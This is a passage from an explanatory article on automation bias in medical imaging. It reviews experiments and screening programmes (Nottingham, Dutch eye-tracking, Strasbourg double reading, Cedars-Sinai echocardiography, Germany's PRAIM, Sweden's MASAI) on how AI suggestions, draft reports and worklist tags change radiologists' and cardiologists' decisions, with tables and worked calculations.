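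These figures compare mammograms that came with a right suggestion and mammograms that came with a wrong one, so they don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without advice. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists in the first row therefore can't be attributed to wrong advice alone. If they would have been right 65% of the time without advice (an invented figure), right advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 45. A wrong category also does not always harm the patient, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision about recall.

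The readers also had some reason to trust the suggestions after seeing ten correct ones in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the comparison between levels of experience but warns against applying the percentages to practice, because the system was simulated.

Experience helped most clearly when the suggestion was too alarming. Inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards a suggested category that was too high, while very experienced ones scored 1.2. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless vessel. When scans had false marks, the inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19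 of 30 readings without the software but in only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Chen's readers were also experienced and also resisted false marks, but they missed cancers that had no mark. Together, the experiments suggest that experience protects a radiologist better against false alarms than against missed findings. This may be because an experienced radiologist has seen thousands of harmless shadows and can recognise one when it is marked, but can't use that knowledge on a spot she never considers. The evidence is thin, since Chen's group tested no inexperienced readers and the aneurysm experiment had only a few readers at each level of experience.

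Radiologists sometimes follow AI advice that is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who secretly shifted 30% of a program's recommendations by one category. When six breast radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own judgement, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment with deliberately wrong advice exists for live ultrasound scanning.

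### Better results with good software

In the Dutch experiment by Gommers and colleagues, the software was seldom wrong. Twelve radiologists with four to 32 years of screening experience read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first alone and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara, the software from the MASAI trial. With the software, the area under their ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Average sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though chance could explain either increase. Total reading time hardly changed.

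With the software, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the region of a cancer instead of 4.4. They did not reach that region any sooner. Gommers suggests that they searched as usual until they displayed the marks, then concentrated on the marked spots.

The researchers also sorted the missed cancers by how long the radiologist had looked at them. They called a miss a search error if she never looked at the cancer, a recognition error if she looked for a second or less, and a decision error if she looked for longer but still passed the woman as normal. By a rough calculation from their percentages, search and recognition errors together fell from about 71 to 34 with the software, while decision errors fell only from about 94 to 81. The software thus seems to have helped mostly by drawing attention to cancers that the radiologists had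 looked at briefly or not at all, although chance could explain the shift between types of error.

The totals also hide large differences between radiologists. With the software, one radiologist with 32 years of experience recalled 11 more women with cancer, but also 12 more healthy women. Another, with 25 years, recalled 14 fewer healthy women and two fewer with cancer. Without the software, the first had recalled unusually few women and the second unusually many, so both moved towards the middle of the group. Some movement in that direction would be expected on any second reading.

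The most useful result in Gommers's thesis is a breakdown by the software's category. Twelve radiologists each read 75 mammograms of women with cancer and 75 of women without, for a total of 900 readings per group.

| Software's category | Women with cancer recalled, without → with software | Healthy women recalled, without → with software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very high | 634 → 677 of 708 | (none) |
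| Medium-high | 79 → 89 of 144 | 26 → 29 of 48 |
| Intermediate | 22 → 19 of 48 | 38 → 41 of 288 |
| Low | (none) | 35 → 10 of 564 |
| All | 735 → 785 of 900 | 99 → 80 of 900 |

Almost all of the improvement came from mammograms on which the software was right. The radiologists did slightly worse with the software when it gave a cancer only an intermediate category or a healthy woman a medium-high one. Each of those groups contains only four women, so the small changes prove little on their own, but they are in the direction one would expect if readers follow the software. For one of the four cancers, eight of the twelve radiologists recalled the woman without the software, and four recalled her with it.

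The experiment could not have revealed a loss like the one in Nottingham, because the software did not put any of the 75 cancers in its "low" category. Its area under the curve was 0.99 on its own, better than that of the radiologists using it. The Dutch and English results are compatible because Gommers and colleagues mostly measured the effect of correct advice, while Chen's group deliberately included a lot of incorrect advice.

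The Dutch study shares some of the English study's weaknesses. The unaided session came first for every reader, half the women had cancer, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. A technical fault also hid the marks on two examinations of healthy women and displayed the wrong category for five others, but the results were similar when all seven were excluded.

### Correcting a draft report

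Software that drafts a report gives the radiologist an answer to edit. Even an empty report form is not entirely neutral. In an experiment in Aachen, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) used a form with every finding preset to "none" or "normal". *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* compared this form with free text and with the same form filled in by software.

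Two medical students and six trainee radiologists each reported on 35 chest X-rays three times. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement (kappa) with the majority vote of six expert radiologists.

| | Free text | Form preset to normal | Form filled in by software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kappa, novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Kappa, more experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray, novices | 114 | 51 | 31 |
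| Seconds per X-ray, more experienced readers | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Seconds of fixation on the X-ray, novices | 28 | 17 | 9 |
| Seconds of fixation on the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The novices looked at the X-ray for about half as long when the software had filled in the form, yet their reports agreed better with the experts'. Their looking time clearly fell compared with free text, but the further reduction from the preset form to the completed one could be due to chance. The more experienced readers hardly changed how long they looked. Both groups paid less attention to areas that the form did not ask about, such as the tops of the lungs. This happened with the preset form too, so a form can narrow a reader's search even without software.

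The software alone had a kappa of 0.81, so the readers would have scored higher if they had signed every form unchanged. The researchers had told them the software was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because it was trained on X-rays and reports from the same hospital and could have learned local habits that the experts shared. Every reader also did the three sessions in the same order, with the software session last.

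In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting sometimes from a standard normal report and sometimes from a draft. The language model GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports, with one to three errors deliberately inserted in half of them. Median reporting time was 573 seconds with the standard report and 435 with a draft. Reports that began as drafts contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began from the standard report.

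The result is encouraging, but it rests on too few reports to show that readers catch a draft's mistakes. The averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, and only about 15 reports began with a faulty draft. The display highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. This would help a reader notice an invented finding, but if the draft missed a finding, the reader would see only an ordinary sentence saying that the organ was normal. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

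*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a larger test, in which software drafted a report, a junior radiologist edited it, and a senior radiologist finalised it. A second junior radiologist reported on the same X-ray without the draft. Reports written with the draft scored higher for quality (4.36 compared with 4.12) and for agreement (4.30 compared with 4.14). These scores are other radiologists' opinions of the reports, so both could rise while the patient's diagnosis remained wrong if a well-written draft misled the junior radiologist and the reviewer in the same way.

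Drafts from current software will often need correction. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which raters found that 18.5% of the software's chest X-ray reports missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' own reports. Radiologists who edit the software's drafts are supposed to catch what it missed, but the experiments so far don't show how often they do.

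### Adding up gains and losses

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, points out that a week after the Nottingham results, the same journal published a study in which software raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. He thinks the results differ because of who was reading beside the software. Part of the difference may simply reflect what was measured, since the headline figure from Nottingham covers only cancers that the software missed, while the other study's figure covers detection as a whole.

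To find the net effect on cancer detection, we need to know how often the software misses a cancer as well as what readers do when it does. If *m* is the share of cancers that the software misses, then:

*net change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × gain on cancers it marks − m × loss on cancers it misses*

The Dutch and English experiments provide rough values. Sensitivity rose by 6.1 points in the Dutch experiment for cancers in the "very high" category and fell by 32 points in the English experiment for cancers that the software missed. Applying these values to the earlier invented group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, gives the following results.

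| Cancers the software misses (of 60) | Extra cancers found among those it marks | Cancers lost among those it misses | Net change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | +2.5 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | +0.2 |
| 18 | 2.6 | 5.8 | −3.2 |

Showing the software's marks helps detection when the software misses fewer than about 16% of cancers and harms it when the software misses more, even though readers' responses to marked and missed cancers stay the same. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the Nottingham set because the researchers had deliberately included cancers it missed.

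The 16% is only an illustration, because it combines different readers and different programs, and the order of sessions may have affected both values. The gain would also be larger for radiologists who miss more cancers on their own. A service could lower *m* by setting the software to mark areas that look less suspicious, but this would put more marks on healthy images. AuntMinnie reports that Chen's readers spent 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

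False alarms need the same calculation, but the experiments are even less informative about them. In the invented group, the software correctly leaves 8,991 healthy women unmarked and wrongly marks 949. Changing the recall rate by one percentage point would affect about 90 of the unmarked women, but only nine or ten of the marked ones. The total therefore depends most on how the software affects readers when it correctly leaves a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked, and the Nottingham set contained only six such mammograms. The Dutch radiologists recalled far fewer healthy women in the "low" category with the software. However, they had recalled 6% of these women without it, more than double the 2.3% of all women whom the Dutch programme recalled in 2024, so a reduction of that size can't carry over to ordinary screening.

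*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with software that was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. Compared with their diagnoses without the software, they corrected 477 mistakes and made 32 new ones, a net improvement of 445. In 93 of the 120 cases where the software was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error. This figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the software. Only 12 correct diagnoses changed to match a wrong suggestion.

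The pathologists erred more often by rejecting correct verdicts from the software than by accepting wrong ones. They made 460 wrong final diagnoses, and the software was wrong only 120 times, so its verdict was correct in at least 340 of those cases. With software this accurate, a general warning against trusting it could easily cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the software's probabilities did not improve their performance on average, but giving them the patient's clinical history did. The software may have improved their readings of some X-rays and worsened their readings of others, so the average does not show that the radiologists ignored it.

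## Whether it matters if the first reader is a person or a machine

Most experiments with AI verdicts compare reading with software against reading alone, so they don't show whether a colleague with the same opinion would have influenced the reader just as much. To find out, some researchers have kept the rest of the process the same and changed only whether a person or software reads the image first. Even then, the reader may trust software more or less than she trusts people, and the software may also make more mistakes than a colleague, or different ones.

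### Second readers after software or a colleague

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. Five radiologists and a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, each drew boxes around the spots they found suspicious. Four other radiologists, with three to 18 years of experience, then acted as second readers, and each read all 220 examinations once. The boxes they saw came from the software for a random half of the examinations and from one of the five radiologists for the rest. A separate random choice determined whether the second reader learned the source. All the boxes looked alike. The second reader could keep a box, dismiss it or add her own, and her decision was final because the experiment had no arbitration.

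The researchers set the software's threshold so it would catch about as many cancers as an average radiologist among the first readers. At that setting, it flagged nearly twice as many healthy breasts.

| | Software first | Radiologist first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Specificity, first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Sensitivity, after second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |
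| Specificity, after second reader | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Recall rate if 0.6% had cancer | 20.8% | 16.8% |

(The paper's abstract presents 85.2% and 79.5% as the software's own results, but they are the final results of the readings in which it went first.)

When the software read first, the final decisions missed more cancers and led to more recalls. At the study's rates, 10,000 readings that included 60 cancers would result in 51 cancers found and 2,080 recalls with the software first, compared with 54 cancers found and 1,680 recalls with a radiologist first. Both recall rates are far higher than a screening programme would accept. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and more than a third of the women had cancer, so the difference between the two reading orders is more useful than the rates themselves.

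Yet the paper also reports that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect opinion from the software as one from a colleague. This estimate comes from a model that controls for whether the first opinion was right. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the software had gone first (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15; the abstract gives 2.05). Twice the odds is less than twice the probability. For example, if second readers corrected half of their colleagues' mistakes, an odds ratio of 2.14 would mean they corrected 68% of the software's.

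Both findings can be true because the software left the second readers many more mistakes to correct. Out of every 1,000 healthy breasts, the software flagged 285, and 205 were still flagged after the second reading. Radiologists reading first flagged 155, which rose to 164 after the second reading. The second readers therefore removed a net 80 of the software's false alarms and added a net nine to the radiologists'. But the software had started with 130 more, so its final total was still higher.

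### Correct flags that readers dismissed

The second readers also rejected the software more often when it was right, dismissing 13 of its correct flags and none from a colleague. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. By a rough calculation from the percentages, if the second readers had kept all 13 flags, they would have found about 92% of the cancers with the software first, slightly more than the 91% they found after a colleague. The odds ratio doesn't show this loss because it pools right and wrong first opinions.

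The second readers therefore seem to have been more reluctant to accept the software's marks than their colleagues', whether right or wrong. But they would probably have overturned more of the software's errors even if they had no opinion about software, because some of its false alarms would mislead hardly anyone. A radiologist's false alarm has already misled one radiologist, so it may well mislead another. Two radiologists later examined 304 of the software's false alarms and found that 33 were on large, coarse calcium deposits and 23 were on tissue where they could see nothing unusual. Second readers rejected 63% of the software's marks on harmless coarse calcium but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

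The experiment can show that second readers stayed closer to their colleagues' opinions than to the software's. It also had no readings without a first opinion, so it can't show whether they stayed too close to either.

### Telling the reader who went first

Because the researchers disclosed the source at random, they could test the effect of knowing it. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.029). These appear to be shares of all readings, not of the errors. The paper's table of outcomes has second readers correcting 213 of 446 errors, or nearly half. (The table also implies more first-reader false alarms than the paper's percentages do, so small differences deserve little weight.)

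Telling readers whether the first opinion came from AI or a colleague raised the odds of a correct final decision by 58% (interval 17% to 114%), with the correctness of that opinion held constant. The abstract attributes the extra corrections to knowing that the first reader was AI, but the results section attributes them to knowing the source, whichever it was. To show that the AI label made readers more careful, the researchers would need to find that disclosure helped more when the first reader was AI than when it was a colleague. They did not test this in their main models. Disclosure may have made readers more attentive whatever the source, or helped them judge how much to rely on each first reader.

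The second reader knew the source for seven of the 13 cancers she dismissed and did not know it for the other six, which suggests that the label had little to do with those mistakes. When she was not told the source, she might sometimes have guessed it from the kind of spot inside the box, but the kind of spot is part of the software's output rather than its label.

### Arbitrators who overruled the software

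Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in London. They replaced the second reader's original decision with a Google program's, then asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. The pairs also arbitrated cases with two human opinions, and they always knew which opinions came from the software.

Judging by the change in specificity, arbitration removed about 73% of the false alarms when the software was one of the two readers, compared with about 60% when both were human. With the software, it also removed more of the early warnings of cancers that the original screening had missed. The study's 39 months of follow-up included 371 women with such cancers, which were found between screening rounds or at the next round.

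| Women whose cancers the original screening missed (of 371) | Two human readers | One human reader and the software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

(These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.)

Adding the software produced warnings for 73 more women, but only ten more would have been recalled. But the arbitrators often had good grounds for overruling it. The researchers examined 84 women with cancer whom the software had correctly flagged for recall and the arbitrators had not. In 36 of them, the software had marked the wrong place. For most of the overruled cases, the arbitrators also had earlier mammograms and could see whether a spot had changed, while the software used only the current images. An arbitrator who dismissed an unchanged spot might have been wrong about the patient without being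 biased against the software.

Researchers have raised similar concerns about ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that also replaced one radiologist with software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's initial findings suggested radiologists agreed with the software too often when it flagged a mammogram wrongly and too rarely when it flagged one correctly. The Strasbourg paper cites a later analysis of the same trial as evidence that software's flags carry less weight in consensus discussions than radiologists' flags do.

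### Cardiologists who could not see the source

In the heart-ultrasound trial by He and colleagues, cardiologists changed the software's tracings less often than those made by sonographers. The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 scans from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, to either the software or one of 25 sonographers for a first tracing of the left ventricle. The sonographers had an average of 14 years in practice. Ten cardiologists then adjusted the tracings without knowing who or what had made them. To keep the source hidden, the researchers had the software trace a single heartbeat, although it could have measured every beat.

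The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the scans first read by the software and 27.2% of those first read by a sonographer (95% interval for the difference, 7.7 to 13.2 percentage points). After each scan, they guessed whether the software or a sonographer had read it first, and were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% and unsure 44%.

The experts' guesses allow a rough test of whether their beliefs about the source mattered. The table gives the average change the experts made to the ejection fraction, in percentage points.

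| Cardiologist's guess | Software's tracings | Sonographers' tracings | Both (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Sonographer | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Unsure | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Cardiologists changed tracings they attributed to software by the same average amount as those they attributed to a sonographer. This is some evidence, though not strong, that their belief about the source did not affect how much they changed a tracing. They guessed the source after they had finished, so the need for a large correction may have influenced the guess.

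### Fewer changes or fewer mistakes

The rate of changes is easy to measure, but it also falls when the expert defers too much, as does the count of corrections to trainees' drafts. Suppose a sonographer and the software both overestimate a patient's ejection fraction by ten points. The sonographer's line is uneven, so the cardiologist checks it carefully and lowers the figure by seven points. She lowers it by only four when she sees the software's smooth line. By the trial's measure, only the sonographer's tracing needed a substantial change, but the final figure is three points too high after the sonographer's tracing and six after the software's.

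Hiding the source would not prevent this, because the cardiologist can still see how the line looks. The same problem affects a count in the trial that is more relevant to treatment. Doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction is around 35% or lower. The cardiologists' changes moved the figure across that threshold in 22 scans (1.3%) that began with the software and 54 (3.1%) that began with a sonographer. Either the sonographers had put more patients on the wrong side of the threshold, or the cardiologists caught more of the sonographers' errors.

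Every scan already had an independent report, which a cardiologist had written in routine care before the trial. The final ejection fractions differed from those earlier figures by an average of 6.29 points in the software group and 7.23 points in the sonographer group, a difference of 0.94 points (interval 0.54 to 1.34). Anchoring alone is therefore a poor explanation for the low rate of changes. If the software's tracings had been no better and the cardiologists had merely accepted them more readily, the final figures in the software group should have been no closer to the earlier reports, and probably further away.

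The quality of the images points the same way. On poor images, cardiologists changed the software's and the sonographers' tracings by about the same amount, 4.2 and 4.3 points. On good images, they changed the software's by 2.0 points and the sonographers' by 3.5. If they had simply deferred to a neat line, they would presumably have done so most on poor images, where a tracing is hardest to check. (Only 236 scans had images rated good, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.)

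The comparison with earlier reports doesn't establish how accurate the final figures were. An earlier report is only another cardiologist's opinion, and it probably started from a sonographer's tracing too. About half of the final figures in each group differed from the earlier report by more than five points. If the software and the cardiologists tended to misjudge the same hearts, their agreement would hide the error. Software trained on many people's measurements may also produce fewer erratic figures, which would bring it closer to most cardiologists without making it more accurate on unusual hearts.

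The comparison also doesn't show that cardiologists corrected the software as much as they should have. They could have started from better tracings and still deferred to them too much. The groups differed by about ten percentage points in the rate of substantial changes, but by only 4.5 points in the rate of substantial differences from the earlier report. Deference may therefore explain some of the first gap, although random variation in the earlier reports would also make the second gap smaller.

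### The same advice with a different label

In both the Strasbourg and Cedars-Sinai experiments, the software and the human first readers produced different output. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, removed that difference by having human experts write all the advice. They showed each of 138 radiologists eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. They told some radiologists that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

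The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Their accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis on both X-rays with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Each radiologist saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label.

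Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) got a somewhat different result in a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They analysed diagnoses from 222 physicians, including radiologists and doctors in emergency and internal medicine. When the advice came without a mark on the X-ray, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.10 times as high if the advice was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person, with an interval from 1.22 to 3.59. When the advice came with a mark, the ratio from the same model was only about 1.2. Among radiologists alone, the AI label improved accuracy by about three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label made them slightly more confident, by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and unlike radiologists in the earlier study, they did not rate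 AI advice as worse.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found another effect that did not carry over to decisions. In their first experiment, 46 people recruited online judged whether X-rays showed a fracture. They agreed equally often with advice labelled "AI" and advice labelled as coming from other participants, but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI advice. The delay persisted in a second experiment that attributed the human advice to expert radiologists. Quick judgements by untrained people say little about how a radiologist works, but they are another sign that people can respond differently to an AI label without following the advice any less.

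Experts therefore don't consistently defer more to software or to staff. The Strasbourg radiologists deferred more to colleagues than to a program with many false alarms, while the cardiologists stayed closer to the software's tracings, which seem to have been better than the sonographers'. The quality of the output explains this contrast better than the label does, although the label may still have a small effect. Readers who respond to a program's overall quality can still misjudge individual marks. When a program raises many false alarms, readers can learn to dismiss its marks, including some on real cancers.

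## Sorted worklists and pre-selected cells in clinical use

In most of the experiments with software, the result appeared beside an image that the reader had already opened. In clinics, she often sees it earlier, in the *worklist*, the on-screen list from which she picks her next examination. The list may mark a patient's entry "normal" or group all such patients under a separate tab. If a routine scan jumps to the top of the queue, she can infer that a person or the software flagged it as urgent. And if a service assigns one reader to low-scoring examinations and two to high-scoring ones, a radiologist who is reading alone knows that the image scored low.

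A worklist also influences when an expert reads an image, which images she reads before it, and which tools she uses. Experimenters usually hold factors like these fixed. Studies of clinical use can therefore reveal behaviour that a laboratory experiment would miss, but the causes of that behaviour are harder to separate.

### The "normal" tag in Germany

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference discusses every woman whom either of them finds suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report a study of this programme called PRAIM. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use their ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI from the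 company Vara, and they chose afresh for each examination. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. (Some of the authors worked for Vara.)

Vara's software scored every examination. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal" in the worklist, and a separate tab let a radiologist read only those, one after another. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert appeared only if the radiologist passed the examination as normal. It showed her the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. The remaining examinations, about 42%, had neither a tag nor an alert.

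This order let the radiologist form a first opinion before she saw any mark, but she could already see from the worklist whether the software had cleared the examination, because cleared examinations carried a tag. Over the whole study, radiologists found about 14 cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations and 0.17 per 1,000 tagged ones.

The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and in some women would never cause harm. The difference in invasive cancers (5.2 and 4.8 per 1,000) could be due to chance.

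The late alert seems to have contributed a good deal to cancer detection. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger it, but it appeared only for the 2,233 that radiologists had first judged normal. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the group's cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that is true only where the other reader had also judged the examination normal. The researchers don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

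Conversely, the "normal" tag could have made radiologists less likely to find the few cancers the software had wrongly cleared, which can be checked roughly using the counts.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
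| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

(The rates are calculated from the published counts, without adjustment.)

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer a little over half as often among tagged women as those in the control group did. That is what one would expect if the tag discouraged them from looking carefully or from acting on a faint suspicion. Their recall rate for tagged women was slightly higher than the control group's, which seems to point the other way. But they also recalled more women in general. Their recall rate was 31% higher for untagged women and only 13% higher for tagged ones, so by their own standards they were relatively reluctant to recall a tagged woman. (The alerts account for part of the 31%.)

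With only 45 cancers in total, chance could explain the difference in detection. So could the way radiologists chose their viewer. If a radiologist noticed a worrying spot on a tagged examination and switched to her usual software for a better look, any cancer she found would count for the control group. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after they accepted alerts.

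### Choosing a viewer by the tag

Eisemann and colleagues had not expected the tag to influence who was in which group. In feedback sessions during the study, radiologists said they often looked at the tag before choosing a viewer. A common routine was to read all the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer, then switch to the ordinary software for the rest.

The radiologists had practical reasons. A suspicious examination was likely to go to a consensus conference, where they could display everyone's annotations easily only if all the readers had used the same viewer. Until an update during the study, Vara's viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four views of the breasts at once. Radiologists wanted that tool most for difficult cases.

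This habit moved cancers out of the AI group. The software had tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal" but only 53% in the control group. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore underestimates the difference in detection:

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple comparison | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Both groups given the same share of tagged examinations (calculated) | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
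| Published model, which also allows for the readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |

The researchers had to abandon their original analysis. They simulated the selection problem to find a method that could correct it, and chose *overlap weighting*. For each set of readers and each kind of tag, they estimated the probability that an examination would end up in the AI group. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group. Readers who nearly always used the same viewer had little influence on the result, because their work provided almost no comparison between viewers.

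The recall rate depends on this adjustment even more than the detection rate does. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. Giving both groups the same share of tags widens the gap, to about 46.6 and 36.4. The gap disappears only when the model also adjusts for who read the images. This correction is reasonable, because the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most often probably already recalled more women, but the finding that detection rose without extra recalls depends heavily on it.

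Some checks support the adjustment. Among untagged examinations, the software rated 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group as highly suspicious, so radiologists don't seem to have moved the worst cases into the control group. A placebo comparison, in which a sound method should find no effect, showed a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a fairly large bias could remain.

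PRAIM shows that a tag can change what experts do before they see an image. The radiologists divided their work into an easy batch and a hard batch and chose a viewer for each. In effect, some of them created their own cleared list, in which they would find roughly one cancer in every 7,700 examinations. Their choice of viewer doesn't show that they judged the images differently. The control group was also not free of the software's influence, because a radiologist could notice that an examination had no tag, open it in her ordinary viewer, and have it count as a reading without AI.

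Reading times are similarly ambiguous. In Vara's viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with no label and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The tagged images may have been easier to read, and the researchers could not measure times in the other viewers. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, a "low" risk category shortened readings of the same mammograms by about a fifth. If Vara's tag had a similar effect, most of the difference between 16 and 30 seconds would be due to differences between the images.

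### MASAI as a test of the whole chain

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided the selection problem by assigning women to the two groups at random. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read. In the AI group, the radiologists could see each examination's score from 1 to 10, and only examinations that scored 10 went to two readers.

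Lång and colleagues had expected the scores to influence the radiologists, and they meant their design "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They thought radiologists would recall fewer healthy women from a list they knew contained little cancer, and miss fewer cancers in a list they knew contained a lot. Results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show how different the lists were.

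| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7, one reader | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9, one reader | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, below the top 1%, two readers | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Top 1% ("10H"), two readers | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

The radiologists had instructions to recall the "10H" women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 189 of the 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Experienced readers with final responsibility for a decision evidently felt free to overrule a strong warning, at least when they saw a reason to in the images.

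The finished trial included 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the rates of *interval cancers*, those found between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just below that limit. The result makes a large increase unlikely but does not establish a reduction.

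Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity deserves some caution because it was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms. However, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, so harmless early cancers in the milk ducts don't explain the difference.

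These are good results for the chain as a whole, but we can't tell from them how the scores affected the radiologists, because several things changed together. The software sorted the women, displayed its scores and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist instead of two read 92% of the examinations, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the marks helped radiologists find ten extra cancers while low scores led them to overlook four, the trial would show a net gain of six, and nobody would know that hiding the scores might have prevented the four misses.

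In the 2023 report, Lång and colleagues took the equal false-positive rates (1.5% in both groups) as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. This is weak evidence, because fewer false alarms among women with low scores could have offset more among women with high scores. The false-positive rate also doesn't capture cancers missed because a radiologist trusted a low score too much. The interval cancers are a better test, but they also reflect the combined effect of every change.

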